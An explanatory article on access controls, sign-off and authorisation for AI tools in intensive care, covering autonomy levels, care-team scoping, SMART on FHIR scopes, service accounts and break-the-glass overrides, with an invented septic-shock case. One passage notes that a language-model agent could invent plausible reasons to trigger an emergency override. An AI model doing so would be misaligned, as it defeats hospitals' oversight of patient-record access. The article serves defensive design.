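# Access limits and human approval for AI decision support in intensive care

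## The intensive care unit, its AI tools and the points where they are controlled

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the hospital ward for patients whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing, or may fail within hours, and who need machines, continuous infusions and constant monitoring. Hospitals have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) software in these wards. Some of it predicts which patients will deteriorate, some recommends treatment or summarises records, and the newest kind prepares orders for a doctor to approve. Hospitals restrict these tools with three controls. They limit which patients' records a tool can read. They require a particular kind of person to approve an order, a procedure or a move between wards before it goes ahead. They also have a clinician sign off the tool's output. Each control acts at a different moment in a patient's care.

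### Who looks after one patient, and what the record carries

A nurse usually looks after one or two patients and stays at or near the bedside. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, examines the patient, writes many of the notes and enters many of the orders. A senior doctor, the intensivist, leads the morning round and is responsible for the plan. A pharmacist checks the drugs, and physiotherapists, dietitians and specialists from other departments visit. In the evening most of these people hand over to others, and at night a single resident may cover the whole unit while the intensivist is on call at home. Staffing differs between countries and hospitals, but ten people can easily have a good reason to open one patient's record in twenty-four hours. The care team (the clinicians currently responsible for a given patient, as the hospital's systems record them) therefore changes at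 least twice a day, and the recorded list can be out of date.

Staff pass information from one shift to the next largely through the electronic health record, the hospital's computer record of the patient. It holds notes, in which clinicians write what they found and what they plan to do, and results, which include laboratory values, scans, and readings from monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps. Staff also enter orders in it. An order is a structured instruction that specifies a drug, dose, route, rate and start time. The doctor who enters the order signs it electronically, and the software then sends it to the pharmacist who checks it and the nurse who gives the drug. Until it is signed, the order is a draft and has no effect. Hospital software had draft orders long before AI was added to it, because nurses and students prepare orders for doctors to sign.

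All this produces far more information than people can use. Kildal (2026), a resident doctor in a Stockholm unit, writes in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* that much of the data is scattered across systems and that clinicians can process only a fraction of it. That is the main reason to use AI in the ICU. It is also why the first control, which limits a tool's access to the record, makes the tool less effective.

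### Four kinds of tool

A risk score turns vital signs, laboratory values and history into a probability, for instance that the patient will die in hospital or develop kidney failure. Researchers have built more of these than any other kind of AI tool for intensive care. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies. Among those that had not reached the bedside, a third aimed to predict death and nearly another third to predict complications. Kildal's group is working on a narrower score for when staff consider taking a patient off the ventilator. If they do it too early, the patient may need the breathing tube again, and if they wait too long, the patient runs avoidable risks from the machine. The score estimates the risk, and staff still make the decision.

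A treatment recommender suggests a specific treatment, such as a dose of fluid or of a drug that raises blood pressure. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from thousands of recorded cases which sequences of actions led to better outcomes. Berkhout and colleagues found 40 reinforcement-learning models, none of which had entered clinical use.

Language-model assistants work on text, condensing a long record into a page or drafting the note that a doctor would otherwise type. A bad summary can do harm only through the person who reads it, but this offers less protection in the middle of the night, when that person may read nothing else.

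An agent is a language-model system that calls software tools to read records or prepare actions over several steps. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, distinguishes agents from older decision support by their ability to plan towards a goal, use tools and adjust to intermediate results. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the agent. An agent therefore does not, by definition, stop and wait for a doctor, so the hospital and its suppliers have to build in that step.

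Product names are an unreliable guide to the kind of tool being sold. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes "autonomous agents" in inpatient pharmacy at Advocate Health, an American hospital group. According to HLTH (2026), the pharmacy agent produces a concise summary of the patient's history, drugs and progress notes, which a pharmacist reads while verifying medication orders. The tool may well gather this material as an agent would, but its output is the kind an assistant produces.

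### A scale of autonomy

A better guide is what a system has permission to do. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, a survey of medical language models, sort them on that basis into four levels:

- Level 0 systems inform. They explain what an MRI scan is and give no advice about any individual.
- Level 1 systems transform and aggregate information, for example by extracting the medication list from a discharge note.
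- Level 2 systems support decisions. They recommend something for a particular patient, but they do not plan tasks, call tools or change the record.
- Level 3 systems are agents under human supervision. The survey's example of a task is "Assemble prior results, draft an order, queue for sign-off."

Ye and colleagues devised the scale to determine what evidence a system needs before anyone trusts it. They treat the problems as cumulative, so an agent at level 3 can still invent facts, as at level 0, and express poorly calibrated confidence, as at level 2. They also describe failures specific to level 3. The agent may form a sound plan but send a malformed request to the record system, a reviewer may accept its work too readily, and the audit trail may be too incomplete to reconstruct what happened.

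At level 2, the clinician has to turn advice into an order by hand. Ye and colleagues count this as a disadvantage because it adds work and invites transcription errors, but they do not discuss a benefit: somebody who types a dose into a field has at least looked at it. At level 3, the clinician only reviews and signs the order, so safety depends more on how good that review is. There is a large literature on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

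The scale is also limited to language models and stops at level 3. A conventional risk score or dose recommender would be closest to level 2, because it concerns one patient and changes nothing. Ye and colleagues expect later systems to carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without a signature each time, if explicit policies and fine-grained access controls allow it, but they do not assign this arrangement a level.

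### Joan Pryce, 67, in septic shock

Joan Pryce is an invented patient whose case shows where the three controls apply. She arrives in intensive care from the emergency department at nine in the evening with pneumonia that has led to septic shock. Her body's response to the infection has lowered her blood pressure so far that her organs receive too little blood, and fluids alone have not restored her blood pressure. Staff have put her on a ventilator, started antibiotics and begun an infusion of noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The team wants a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 millimetres of mercury. At two in the morning it is 58, although the nurse has raised the noradrenaline dose twice. The night resident opens a level 3 agent and asks what to do next.

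**The tool reads the record.** The agent retrieves Mrs Pryce's pressures, pump rates, laboratory results and notes. The first control, access scoping, limits a user or a tool to a defined set of patients, data types and actions. When access is scoped by care team, the agent can open her record because the resident belongs to her team, but it cannot open the record of a man in the next bed whom another team looks after. The limit can also exclude useful information, such as the emergency department's notes. The agent then works without them, and its answer may not show that anything is missing.

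**The tool recommends.** The agent proposes adding vasopressin, a second drug that narrows blood vessels, at 0.03 units a minute. None of the three controls applies to the reasoning behind this recommendation. A treatment recommender would stop here, and the resident would enter the order by hand or ignore the advice.

**The agent drafts an order.** It fills in the drug, concentration and rate, and saves them as a draft. Access scoping also applies here, because it covers actions as well as records. The hospital can let the agent save drafts but not sign them, or bar it from drafting orders for certain drugs.

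The resident compares the draft with the chart, corrects it if necessary, and signs. This is sign-off, a clinician's recorded approval of a tool's output, which lets the output take effect. An authorisation requirement is a rule that an action cannot proceed until a named kind of person has approved it. The two are easy to confuse because one click can satisfy both. Suppose the hospital lets only the intensivist decide whether to add a second vessel-narrowing drug, such as vasopressin. Then the resident's signature is not enough and somebody has to telephone the intensivist, even if the resident thought of the drug without the tool. Sign-off can also be needed when authorisation is not. If the agent writes a summary of the night for the morning round, a clinician signs it off before it enters the record, but nobody needs to authorise it because the summary involves no action on the patient.

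**The order is carried out.** The pharmacist verifies the order, and the nurse checks the drug and the pump settings against it and starts the infusion. If hospital rules require the pharmacist's check before the drug is given, that check is a further authorisation requirement, though the rules may let the nurse start first in an emergency. Either the pharmacist or the nurse can still catch a wrong rate that the resident signed. Once the pump is running, the three controls have no further effect on the order, and the nurse watches the monitor to see whether the pressure rises.

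Some days later, if she recovers, the agent might prepare a request to move her to an ordinary ward. An intensivist would have to approve the move before she left, for much the same reasons, though the risks would be different.

### How far such tools have come by late 2026

Mrs Pryce's agent goes further than published practice. Berkhout and colleagues placed each of their 1,263 studies, published between July 2020 and June 2024, on a nine-level scale of technical maturity that NASA first developed. Of these, 936 (74%) were at level 4 or below, which means a prototype at best. Another 302 (24%) had tested a model in settings other than the one it came from. Only 25 (2%) had put a model into a clinical environment. Five of those hid the results from staff, five tested whether the model fitted the work, and fifteen measured its effect. No study reached level 9, integration into routine practice.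 Just over half of the 25 analysed images or video, and none predicted death, the most common aim among the other studies. None of the thirty studies that used large language models had brought the model into the clinical workflow.

These figures count publications, so the 2% is not the share of units that use AI. A product that a hospital bought and never wrote up does not appear, and the reviewers excluded any model meant for use beyond intensive care, which removes the early-warning scores that run across whole hospitals. The search closed in June 2024, about twenty months before the first of the products described below. Still, the share of studies that reached clinical integration rose only from 1% in 2020 to 3% in 2024, which gives little reason to expect a sudden jump afterwards. In February 2026 Kildal still wrote that very few promising models reach everyday ICU practice and that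 randomised trials are scarce in every branch of medicine.

Commercial software has moved faster, though mostly outside intensive care. On 2 February 2026 Oracle (2026), which sells one of the main American record systems, added order creation to its Clinical AI Agent. The software listens during an appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up visits, using the patient's order history and the doctor's usual choices. A physician then reviews and approves the orders. Epic released a rival two days later, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Epic is the largest supplier, with 43.7% of the acute-care market according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic says its AI Charting listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders. Corey Miller, an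 Epic vice president, told Healthcare Dive that providers must review notes and suggested orders before they place them, and that Epic and its customers track how many changes clinicians make to the drafts. Tracking changes is useful, but the results are hard to interpret because clinicians may leave a draft unchanged without having read it.

Both companies built order drafting around the conversation between doctor and patient. A sedated patient on a ventilator cannot have that conversation, and neither company mentioned intensive care in its announcement. Note-writing software has come closer to intensive care units like Mrs Pryce's. In March, Oracle (2026) extended its note-writing software to emergency departments and inpatient wards, where it builds a daily progress note from earlier notes and clinicians' discussions of matters such as overnight events and medication changes. Fierce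 Healthcare reported in August that 11 health systems were using Epic's charting tool for bedside nursing and more than 300 were using Epic's record summaries. By then, Epic's platform for building agents had early adopters, and wide availability was due in 2027.

Hospital executives who spoke to Becker's Hospital Review also described agents doing mostly administrative work. At Intermountain Health, for example, an agent had sorted more than 150,000 computer-support requests in five months. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said high-stakes clinical uses were "in the first inning", and Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

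A hospital can also connect its Epic records to a general-purpose model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced a link between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and other health organisations, with UCSF Health as a pilot partner (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary with references to the chart. In OpenAI's own evaluation, physicians judged responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 40. The tasks included medication review and handover summaries, but OpenAI reported no separate result for intensive care.

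OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a read-only connection that cannot place orders or change the record. Each clinician connects through a personal Epic sign-in, and the plugin can open only the charts that clinician can open. In the Pryce example, the resident could ask the plugin about Mrs Pryce's night but would then have to enter the vasopressin by hand.

In November, OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) described agents that click, type and move between applications as a member of staff would. It lists uses such as authorisation requests to insurers, referrals, discharge planning and outreach between visits. Organisations can configure approvals and the agent's access. Such an agent works with the same screens as clinicians, and an order screen has a button for signing the order. Whether the agent could press that button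 for Mrs Pryce would depend on its login permissions and the approvals the hospital had set up.

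## Limiting a tool to the patients of one care team

A tool that answers questions about Mrs Pryce needs her record, but it may also be able to open other patients' records, depending on how the hospital grants access. The simplest method is role-based access control, which bases permissions on a person's job. An administrator creates the role of nurse, attaches permissions to it, such as reading medication charts, and adds each nurse to the role. A newly hired nurse then needs one entry rather than hundreds. But the permission covers a type of document for every patient, so a nurse who may read Mrs Pryce's medication chart may also read that of a woman on the maternity ward whom the nurse will never meet. An AI tool using the same login can read both charts, and far faster than a person could.

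### From the job to the patient

An administrator could try to narrow access by adding roles such as "nurse for bed 7 tonight". *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the American standards institute NIST, uses the usual term "role explosion" for the result, which is many ad hoc roles with few members each. In an intensive care unit, someone would have to create and delete these roles at every shift change.

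Thomas's *Team-based Access Control (TMAC)* (1997) describes a case that resembles Mrs Pryce's. A patient with pneumonia goes from the emergency room to a general ward, starts bleeding from the gut, has a heart attack during an endoscopy and moves to the coronary care unit, where a cardiology team takes over. Roles can express the rule that physicians order laboratory tests and nurses do not, but not the rule that a physician may order tests for this patient only while on this patient's team. When the patient is discharged, an administrator could end one physician's access to the record only by removing the permission from the role, and every physician would then lose it for every patient.

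Thomas proposed separating holding a permission from being able to use it. A cardiologist's role still gives permission to read notes and order tests, but the permission stays inactive until the cardiologist joins a patient's team, and then it works for that patient only. A team consists of a list of people with their roles and a list of the records they need. The software has to add and remove members, and switch the whole team's permissions on and off. Thomas wanted ordinary events in the hospital's system to trigger these steps, because relying on a security administrator would be slow and error-prone. He presented these as preliminary ideas in a workshop paper and reported no trial in a hospital.

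*Flexible Team-Based Access Control Using Contexts* (Georgiadis, Mavridis and colleagues, 2001) added time and place to team-based access control and described a prototype built on an ordinary database. In its example, an emergency team has four patients, a window from 10:00 to 12:00 and three permitted locations. A doctor on the team who asks for data on one of these patients at 11:30 from emergency room 1 gets them. The system would refuse the same request from emergency room 2, which is not on the team's list. A location rule like this would suit intensive care badly, because the intensivist who takes the resident's call at two in the morning is at home.

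In the example, Georgiadis and colleagues combine the permissions of everyone on the team, which matters for AI tools because it can give members more access than their own roles allow. The doctor's role covers fields 1, 2 and 3 of the patient table and the head nurse's covers 1, 3 and 4, so Chris ends up with all four, and the request that succeeds at 11:30 includes field 4. By the same rule, a junior nurse whose role covers two fields would gain the other two when Chris joined. The paper lists stricter ways of combining permissions, such as taking the minimum. If the team is meant to narrow access, each member should keep only the permissions of their own role.

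Attribute-based access control is more general. Hu and colleagues define it as granting or denying a request by checking attributes of the person, the record and the circumstances against a set of rules. A role is one such attribute, and others include department, recent privacy training and time of day. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes how this usually works for health records. One component intercepts the request, another looks up the attributes it needs, and a third applies the rules and returns permit or deny. This policy engine is ordinary software that decides by fixed rules.

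Attribute-based control can therefore limit access to a patient's care team, but it does not guarantee that limit. One of Hu and colleagues' examples lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. This is narrower than giving access to all nurses, but each of these nurse practitioners can still read every heart patient's record. Access is limited to a patient's care team only if the hospital maintains an accurate attribute showing who is currently on that team.

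### The access decision

For a tool that a clinician is using, the decision can be written as a conjunction, in which every condition has to hold:

allow(u, t, p, d, a) = role(u, d, a) ∧ team(u, p, now) ∧ tool(t, d, a) ∧ purpose = care

Here u is the user, t the tool, p the patient, d the type of data and a the action. The user's role must permit that action on that type of data, the user must currently be on the patient's care team, the hospital must allow the tool to take that action, and the purpose must be care. If any of these conditions is false, the request is refused.

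The resident working at two in the morning has a role that covers reading charts and ordering drugs, and the rota puts the resident on Mrs Pryce's team. The hospital lets the agent read records and save drafts, so the agent can prepare the vasopressin order. If the agent tries to sign the order, the tool condition fails, although the resident could sign it by hand. If the resident asks the agent about a cousin on the surgical ward, the team condition fails.

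Purpose is the weakest of the four conditions because software cannot observe it. A hospital can ask users to state a reason, or register separate tools for care and research, but a nurse who opens an assigned patient's psychiatric history out of curiosity still passes all four checks.

### How membership begins and ends

Limiting a tool to one care team's patients is only as reliable as the list of those patients. Hospitals can build this list from four kinds of record, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

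| Record | Membership begins | Membership ends | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The nurse in charge allocates a patient | The shift ends or the patient is reallocated | The colleague covering a break is missing |
| Rota | The on-call period starts | The period ends | Two doctors swap a night and tell nobody |
| Ward location | The patient gets a bed on the unit | The patient leaves the unit | Everyone on the unit counts as the team |
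| Referral | The team asks for a specialist's opinion | The specialist closes the referral | Nobody closes it |

Thomas's scenario uses several of these. A scheduling department places staff on a team in advance, a gastroenterologist joins when the ward asks for a consultation, and a receiving team gets access when the sending unit requests the transfer. Some people fit none of them well. For example, a pharmacist who verifies orders for six wards belongs to no bedside team, so the hospital might grant access through the order and end it some hours after verification.

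Access needs to continue for a short time after a patient is discharged or a shift ends. Thomas would deactivate every permission at discharge, but residents often finish the paperwork afterwards, and a nurse may need to correct an entry half an hour after handing over. Muslim and Grégoire avoid part of this problem by giving whoever wrote a record permanent access to it, regardless of the other rules. A fixed grace period is less precise but covers more cases. If the list wrongly excludes someone who is treating the patient, that person needs a logged emergency override.

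Hu and colleagues mention that a system can attach a freshness score to an attribute to show how recent the information is. A membership that the charge nurse confirmed this evening deserves more trust than one left over from a referral three weeks ago. It would be sensible to check the score before an agent acts on the list without human review.

### Whose rights the tool uses

A tool can access the patient record with the signed-in clinician's permissions, as OpenAI's Epic plugin does, or through a service account, a login that belongs to the software and has its own permissions. Service accounts are convenient because the tool keeps working when nobody is signed in, and its supplier has to set up only one connection.

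Suppose a hospital gives an assistant a service account that can read every inpatient's record, and a nurse with two patients asks it which people on the unit have tested positive for HIV. The record system would block this request from the nurse's own account, but it returns the results to the assistant's account, and the assistant passes them on. Staff might also see other patients' records unintentionally, for example by asking for cases similar to their own patient's and getting an answer that quotes someone else's notes.

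Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its wide authority on behalf of someone who has less. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that every agent acting for other people is a potential confused deputy. Tallam's remedy is to give an agent only the unexpired permissions that every member of the chain of delegation holds.

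For one clinician and one tool, this means the intersection of their rights:

permitted = clinician's rights ∩ tool's rights

Access must be limited by both the tool's rights and the clinician's. The tool's rights alone would let the nurse learn about 600 people, and the clinician's rights alone would let the resident's agent sign orders, because the resident can. When both limits apply, the nurse's tool has access to only two charts, and the resident's agent can draft orders but not sign them. This rule also follows from the access formula, in which the role and team conditions describe the clinician and the tool condition describes the software.

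The record system can apply this rule only if it receives both identities. Tallam argues that existing policy engines typically check only the most recent caller. In a hospital, that would often be the service account, with no clinician's name attached. Evidence for the proposed replacement is still limited. A reference implementation of its decision-making core kept authority within the correct limits in every trial and took only microseconds per decision, but Tallam did not test it with a live agent or in a hospital. Enforcing such limits when a language model chooses its own steps is a separate problem.

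### What SMART on FHIR can express

Outside software usually has to request permissions in a standard form. FHIR is a format for health data that sorts a record into types of resource, such as Observation for laboratory results and vital signs, MedicationRequest for drug orders, and DocumentReference for notes. SMART on FHIR adds a way for an application to connect and request access. US federal regulation requires every certified record system to support SMART on FHIR, according to *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by SMART Health IT, the Boston Children's Hospital team that originated the standard.

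In the narrowest arrangement, the resident opens Mrs Pryce's record and clicks on the tool from there. The record system starts the tool and passes it a code for the current session. The tool returns the code with a list of the permissions it requests, known as scopes. The system may grant all, some or none of them, and sends back an access token with Mrs Pryce's patient number. Every patient-level scope in that token applies only to her.

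The resident will probably never see this list. Mandel, Gottlieb and Mandl write in *Comments on ASTP Diagnostic Imaging Interoperability RFI* that clinicians expect to start an application without an extra click, which typically means the organisation's policies apply automatically. The decision therefore lies with whoever configured the tool for the hospital, perhaps a year earlier.

The current *SMART App Launch* specification from HL7, the body that publishes FHIR, defines each scope by a level, a resource type and letters for the permitted actions: c for create, r for read, u for update, d for delete and s for search.

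| Scope | What the tool may do |
|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs | Read and search results and vital signs for the patient in the open chart |
| user/Observation.rs | Do the same for every patient whom the signed-in user may see |
| system/Observation.rs | Do the same, with no user present, for all the patients the hospital has configured |
| patient/MedicationRequest.c | Create drug orders for the patient in the open chart, but not read existing ones |

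Separate letters let a hospital allow Mrs Pryce's agent to read her notes and create an order, but not change or delete anything. The record system enforces these limits whatever the model does. SMART Health IT told the American device regulator that an application with read-only scopes cannot place an order through that connection, however it reasons. However, scopes do not restrict an agent that clicks through the ordinary screens.

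Write permissions are broad. HL7 notes that an application that only needs to add blood pressures must get permission to add every kind of observation. By the same logic, permission to create drug orders does not alone separate a draft from an active order, or vasopressin from morphine. The current version lets a hospital narrow a scope with a search condition, for example to laboratory results only, but HL7 is still seeking agreement on a common set of conditions for systems to support. For now, a hospital that wants its agent to draft orders but not sign them should check that the record system itself prevents the agent from signing.

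The largest gap is in limiting access to a care team's patients. HL7 states that neither SMART nor the core of FHIR provides a way to model the permissions underlying the scopes. A user-level scope covers whatever the user may see, and the record system must determine what that is. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes*, a record supplier's guide for developers, likewise describes scopes as limiting an application within what its user can already do. The same user-level scope therefore exposes two patients in a hospital that checks care teams and all patients in one that checks only users' jobs, and a supplier can truthfully call its tool SMART-compliant in both.

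An application can request a renewable token that stays usable after the clinician has logged off. The application can then keep its access after the shift ends if the record system relies on an earlier check of the care team instead of checking again at each request.

Refusals may also be invisible. HL7 warns that a search can return the code for success even when the underlying permissions have excluded some results. A tool that receives two of Mrs Pryce's three blood cultures this way has no sign that a third exists. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026), a prototype design for record summaries, proposes labelling each part of the record as present, empty, unavailable, failed or not queried, so that a missing allergy list does not look like an absence of allergies. It has no label for "withheld", so a filtered reply would count as present or empty, and the withheld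 results would look as if they did not exist.

Published tests of agents can easily miss problems with access control. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives agents realistic FHIR calls for reading records and creating orders, but it runs each task on a separate server that holds only the relevant patient's record. An agent cannot open the wrong patient's chart there, so a good score is not evidence of good access control.

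### A hospital with 600 inpatients

The table compares the designs using invented but plausible numbers for a hospital with 600 inpatients. Twenty of them are in an intensive care unit, where each nurse looks after two patients and one resident covers the unit at night. For each person, the table counts the current inpatients whose records a tool could read on that person's behalf.

| Design | For the nurse | For the night resident |
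|---|---|---|
| Clinician's rights, role only | 600 | 600 |
| Clinician's rights, ward location | 20 | 20 |
| Clinician's rights, assignment or rota | 2 | 20 |
| Patient-level launch from one open chart | 1 at a time | 1 at a time |
| Service account for all inpatients, no check on the user | 600 | 600 |
| The same service account, intersected with assignment or rota | 2 | 20 |

Basing access on assignments instead of roles cuts the nurse's exposure by a factor of 300 and the resident's by a factor of 30. The resident's entire reduction comes from the ward boundary, because at night the resident's team covers the whole unit. Team-scoped access reduces exposure least for the people with the widest duties, who are also the most likely to ask an agent for help at night.

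Launching the tool from an open chart is only as strict as the hospital's limits on who can open that chart. In a hospital that checks only staff roles, the nurse can open any of the 600 charts and start the tool from each in turn. Launching it this way does prevent a single question from covering many patients, and it makes the tool less likely to mix up two patients' results.

Ten nurses are on duty in Mrs Pryce's unit. Any of them could have a tool read her record under the location rule, but only one could under strict assignment. Because that nurse takes breaks, the hospital could pair nurses to cover each other's patients. Two nurses could then reach her record, and each nurse could reach four records, which is still less than 1% of the 600. Pairing should also spare staff many emergency overrides, so it seems a better choice than strict assignment for most units.

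None of these figures measures how much of each record a tool can read. A limit by patient lets the tool read Mrs Pryce's emergency department notes, because they are part of her record. A limit by ward might exclude them if the hospital applies it according to where staff wrote the note rather than where the patient is now.

### Scores that run over every patient

A hospital-wide early-warning score cannot work if it is limited to one clinician's patients. Its purpose is to find patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse unnoticed. If it ran only when a nurse opened a chart, it would mainly score patients who already had someone's attention. It therefore needs to read all 600 records continuously, without a user. HL7's example of a system-level scope is an alert engine that monitors every laboratory observation in a health system.

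Copying the data periodically would require less standing access, but the standard export method is slow. SMART Health IT cites a 2024 evaluation in which exporting the records of about a thousand patients took 26 to 35 hours at three of the five sites tested. The figures date from 2023, and suppliers have since pledged to improve. A score that should change within the hour still needs a live connection and a service account that is always on.

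The intersection rule cannot apply here because no clinician is using the tool, but the hospital can limit the account in other ways. The account may need to read vital signs and laboratory results but not notes, and it does not need to create orders. If the score is only for intensive care, the account needs access to only 20 patients. When someone views the scores, the hospital can apply the team condition to that person. The account reads 600 records, but the nurse sees two scores and the night resident sees 20. A rapid-response team, which goes to deteriorating patients on other wards, might see every patient whose score is above a threshold. If that is one patient in twenty, the team sees 30 names.

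How well this compensates depends on what the output contains. A number alone reveals little about a patient's history, but adding the reasons for it, such as a recent positive culture or a particular drug, reveals much more, and a ranked list on a corridor screen shows that information to anyone who walks past. The arrangement fails altogether if the supplier adds a chat window that lets staff query the same account, because they can then search all 600 records. Limits on output also don't protect against a stolen password, since anyone with the service account's credentials can read everything the account can. The data types and patients the account can access therefore have to be cut first.

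## Emergency access, audit and how well record limits hold in hospitals

A clinician who is wrongly left off the care-team list can still open the record through emergency access, an override that is logged. Staff call it "break the glass", a name that *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* traces to the glass people break to set off a fire alarm. How often staff need the override is a fair measure of how well the access limit fits their work.

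### Breaking the glass for Mrs Pryce

Suppose the vasopressin does not raise Mrs Pryce's blood pressure, and at half past two the night resident asks the on-call cardiologist to examine her heart with ultrasound. The cardiologist has never met her, and the resident has had no time to enter a referral. When the cardiologist searches for her record, the system finds no link between them and refuses access, but offers a way to override the refusal. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to hospital records, contrasts the hospital rule of allowing access in case of doubt with the software for railway signals and nuclear plants, which denies it.

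The cardiologist then chooses a reason from a list or types one. The system may also ask for the password again, which stops a passer-by from using an open screen. Access is temporary and often partial. Hystad describes systems that open one part of the record at a time, so the cardiologist might have to repeat the step to get from the laboratory results to last year's clinic letters. The system records the user, patient, time and reason in a log, often separate from the log of ordinary access. Rodrigues, Costa-Pereira and Orvalho (2013) point out in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* that the system can also alert a responsible person at once.

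The last step is review. Under the Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, the hospital must document the justification and follow up every use of emergency access as a nonconformity, a departure from normal procedure that somebody must explain. In Mrs Pryce's case, a reviewer could confirm the next day that the resident had asked for the ultrasound and have the missing referral entered.

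If the cardiologist opens an AI agent during those minutes, the hospital has to decide whether the override extends to it. It seems reasonable to let the agent read what the cardiologist has just opened, for that patient and until the access expires. Letting the agent trigger the override itself would be a mistake, because a language model can write a plausible reason for opening any record.

### Who is on the team tonight

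Emergency access works best when refusals are rare, but they would be common in intensive care. Covering residents, visiting specialists and agency nurses on their first shift may all be missing from the access list. When a patient's heart stops, several people need the record within a minute, and none of them should have to type a justification. The quickest way around a refusal is to use a screen that a colleague has left open, which means their actions are logged under the colleague's name.

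The number of refusals depends on the hospital's care-team list, which can be very incomplete. On two cardiology wards of a large academic medical centre, an average of 30.8 clinicians opened the chart of each patient who stayed three to five days. The record system's module for listing care providers listed 2.7 clinicians per patient. A separate order, which the hospital had created mainly to record the responsible senior doctor more accurately, listed 2.1. Neither included pharmacists, dietitians or social workers. If the hospital had enforced the longer list, about 28 of the 31 people would have needed an override. Some of the 31 may have had no good reason to look, but curiosity could hardly explain a gap of that size. The comparison dates from 2011 and does not come from intensive care.

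Later work has inferred the team from clinicians' activity in the record, with better results. Riman, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Use of Electronic Health Record Metadata to Identify Nurse-Patient Assignments*, studied 38 intensive care units in Pennsylvania. They divided each patient's stay into twelve-hour shifts and, for each shift, picked the nurse who had charted at the most separate times, breaking ties by the longest interval between first and last entry. This method identified a single nurse for 97.3% of 748,771 patient shifts. A nurse on the research team checked 200 of the shifts by hand and found the method was right in 93%.

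The method needs the shift's charting, so it cannot decide who may open a record when the shift starts at seven in the evening. Most of its errors also came at admission, transfer and discharge. Mrs Pryce would have been hardest to match to a nurse in the hour when she came up from the emergency department, which is also when new staff most needed her history. In about 19% of the shifts, more than one nurse had charted on the same patient. Some were probably finishing notes from the previous shift and others helping in an emergency, but a rule of one nurse per patient would have denied access to all but one of them. This further supports pairing nurses and allowing a grace period after a shift.

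The figures are similar for the clinician in charge. *Using electronic health records to identify the daily primary provider during hospitalization* (Ingraham, Shyu and colleagues, 2024) compared an algorithm with a physician's reading of the chart for 200 hospital patients, and the two agreed on 93% of 3,626 patient-days. In a twenty-bed unit, that error rate would list the wrong clinician for one or two patients every day. This is acceptable for research, but for access control it would be acceptable only if the responsible doctor could also get access another way, such as through the rota.

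Live data are harder to assemble. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation combined doctors' and nurses' schedules, bed locations and the record system's treatment-team lists for a hospital in Raleigh, North Carolina, to automate a spreadsheet that matched staff to patients. It suspended the project, partly because it had trouble linking incoming staff to particular floors and dealing with travel and floating nurses. The nurses in charge of the units already knew the assignments, so automation saved them almost no time. The institute kept the data feed and says it can now send an alert to the right nurse and doctor. Errors in the feed would be more serious for an access rule than for alerts, because they would shut out the right nurse rather than just send a nuisance alert to the wrong one.

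### When the exception becomes routine

Norwegian hospital record systems have two overrides for situations that the ordinary access rules don't fit. One is for emergencies. The other is for legitimate needs that the rules failed to foresee, such as a visit to a patient on another ward, a test result that arrives from outside or a telephone call from a relative. In DIPS, the country's most widely used hospital record system, staff call these blue-light and green-light access. For blue-light access, users must type a reason, and they can then see nearly all the medical data, although a hospital can hold back psychiatric notes. For green-light access, users pick a reason from a list.

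Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They concluded that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Hystad gives figures from Rostad's later doctoral work, which covered eight hospitals in central Norway for one month. Staff used the general override 54,096 times, or 17% of all record views, and the emergency override 67 times, which Hystad gives as 0.07%. The two percentages cannot refer to the same total, since the first implies about 318,000 views and the second about 96,000. The counts are more useful, and show that staff overrode the rules for ordinary work about 800 times for every emergency use.

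A project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found a similar share, with staff using the general override for about 15% of all the documents they opened. Among those who used it most, a third did not consciously choose a reason. The project also interviewed 17 heavy users. About half found the step irritating, and the rest had got used to it.

Habit is the more worrying explanation for security. A stated reason is useful because the user pauses to give it and a reviewer can check it against the facts. If a nurse picks the first reason on the list forty times a week, the entry shows only that the nurse wanted access. This habit also hides misuse, because someone who opens a neighbour's record leaves the same entry. The 67 emergency uses remained useful to review because there were few enough for one person to read in a day.

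These figures concern the same kind of rule that a hospital would now apply to an AI tool, but they all predate such tools and none is specific to intensive care. A unit with more visiting staff than most would probably need more overrides.

Hospitals can respond to heavy use by improving the team list or by giving everyone wider access, but widening access is much easier. In 2012, Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway introduced a system that granted access when a clinician made a decision about a patient's care, such as accepting a referral. According to its closing report, which Hystad cites, the software could not be adapted to every user's work and staff found the overrides cumbersome. The hospital therefore gave wider access than it had planned.

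### What inspectors found

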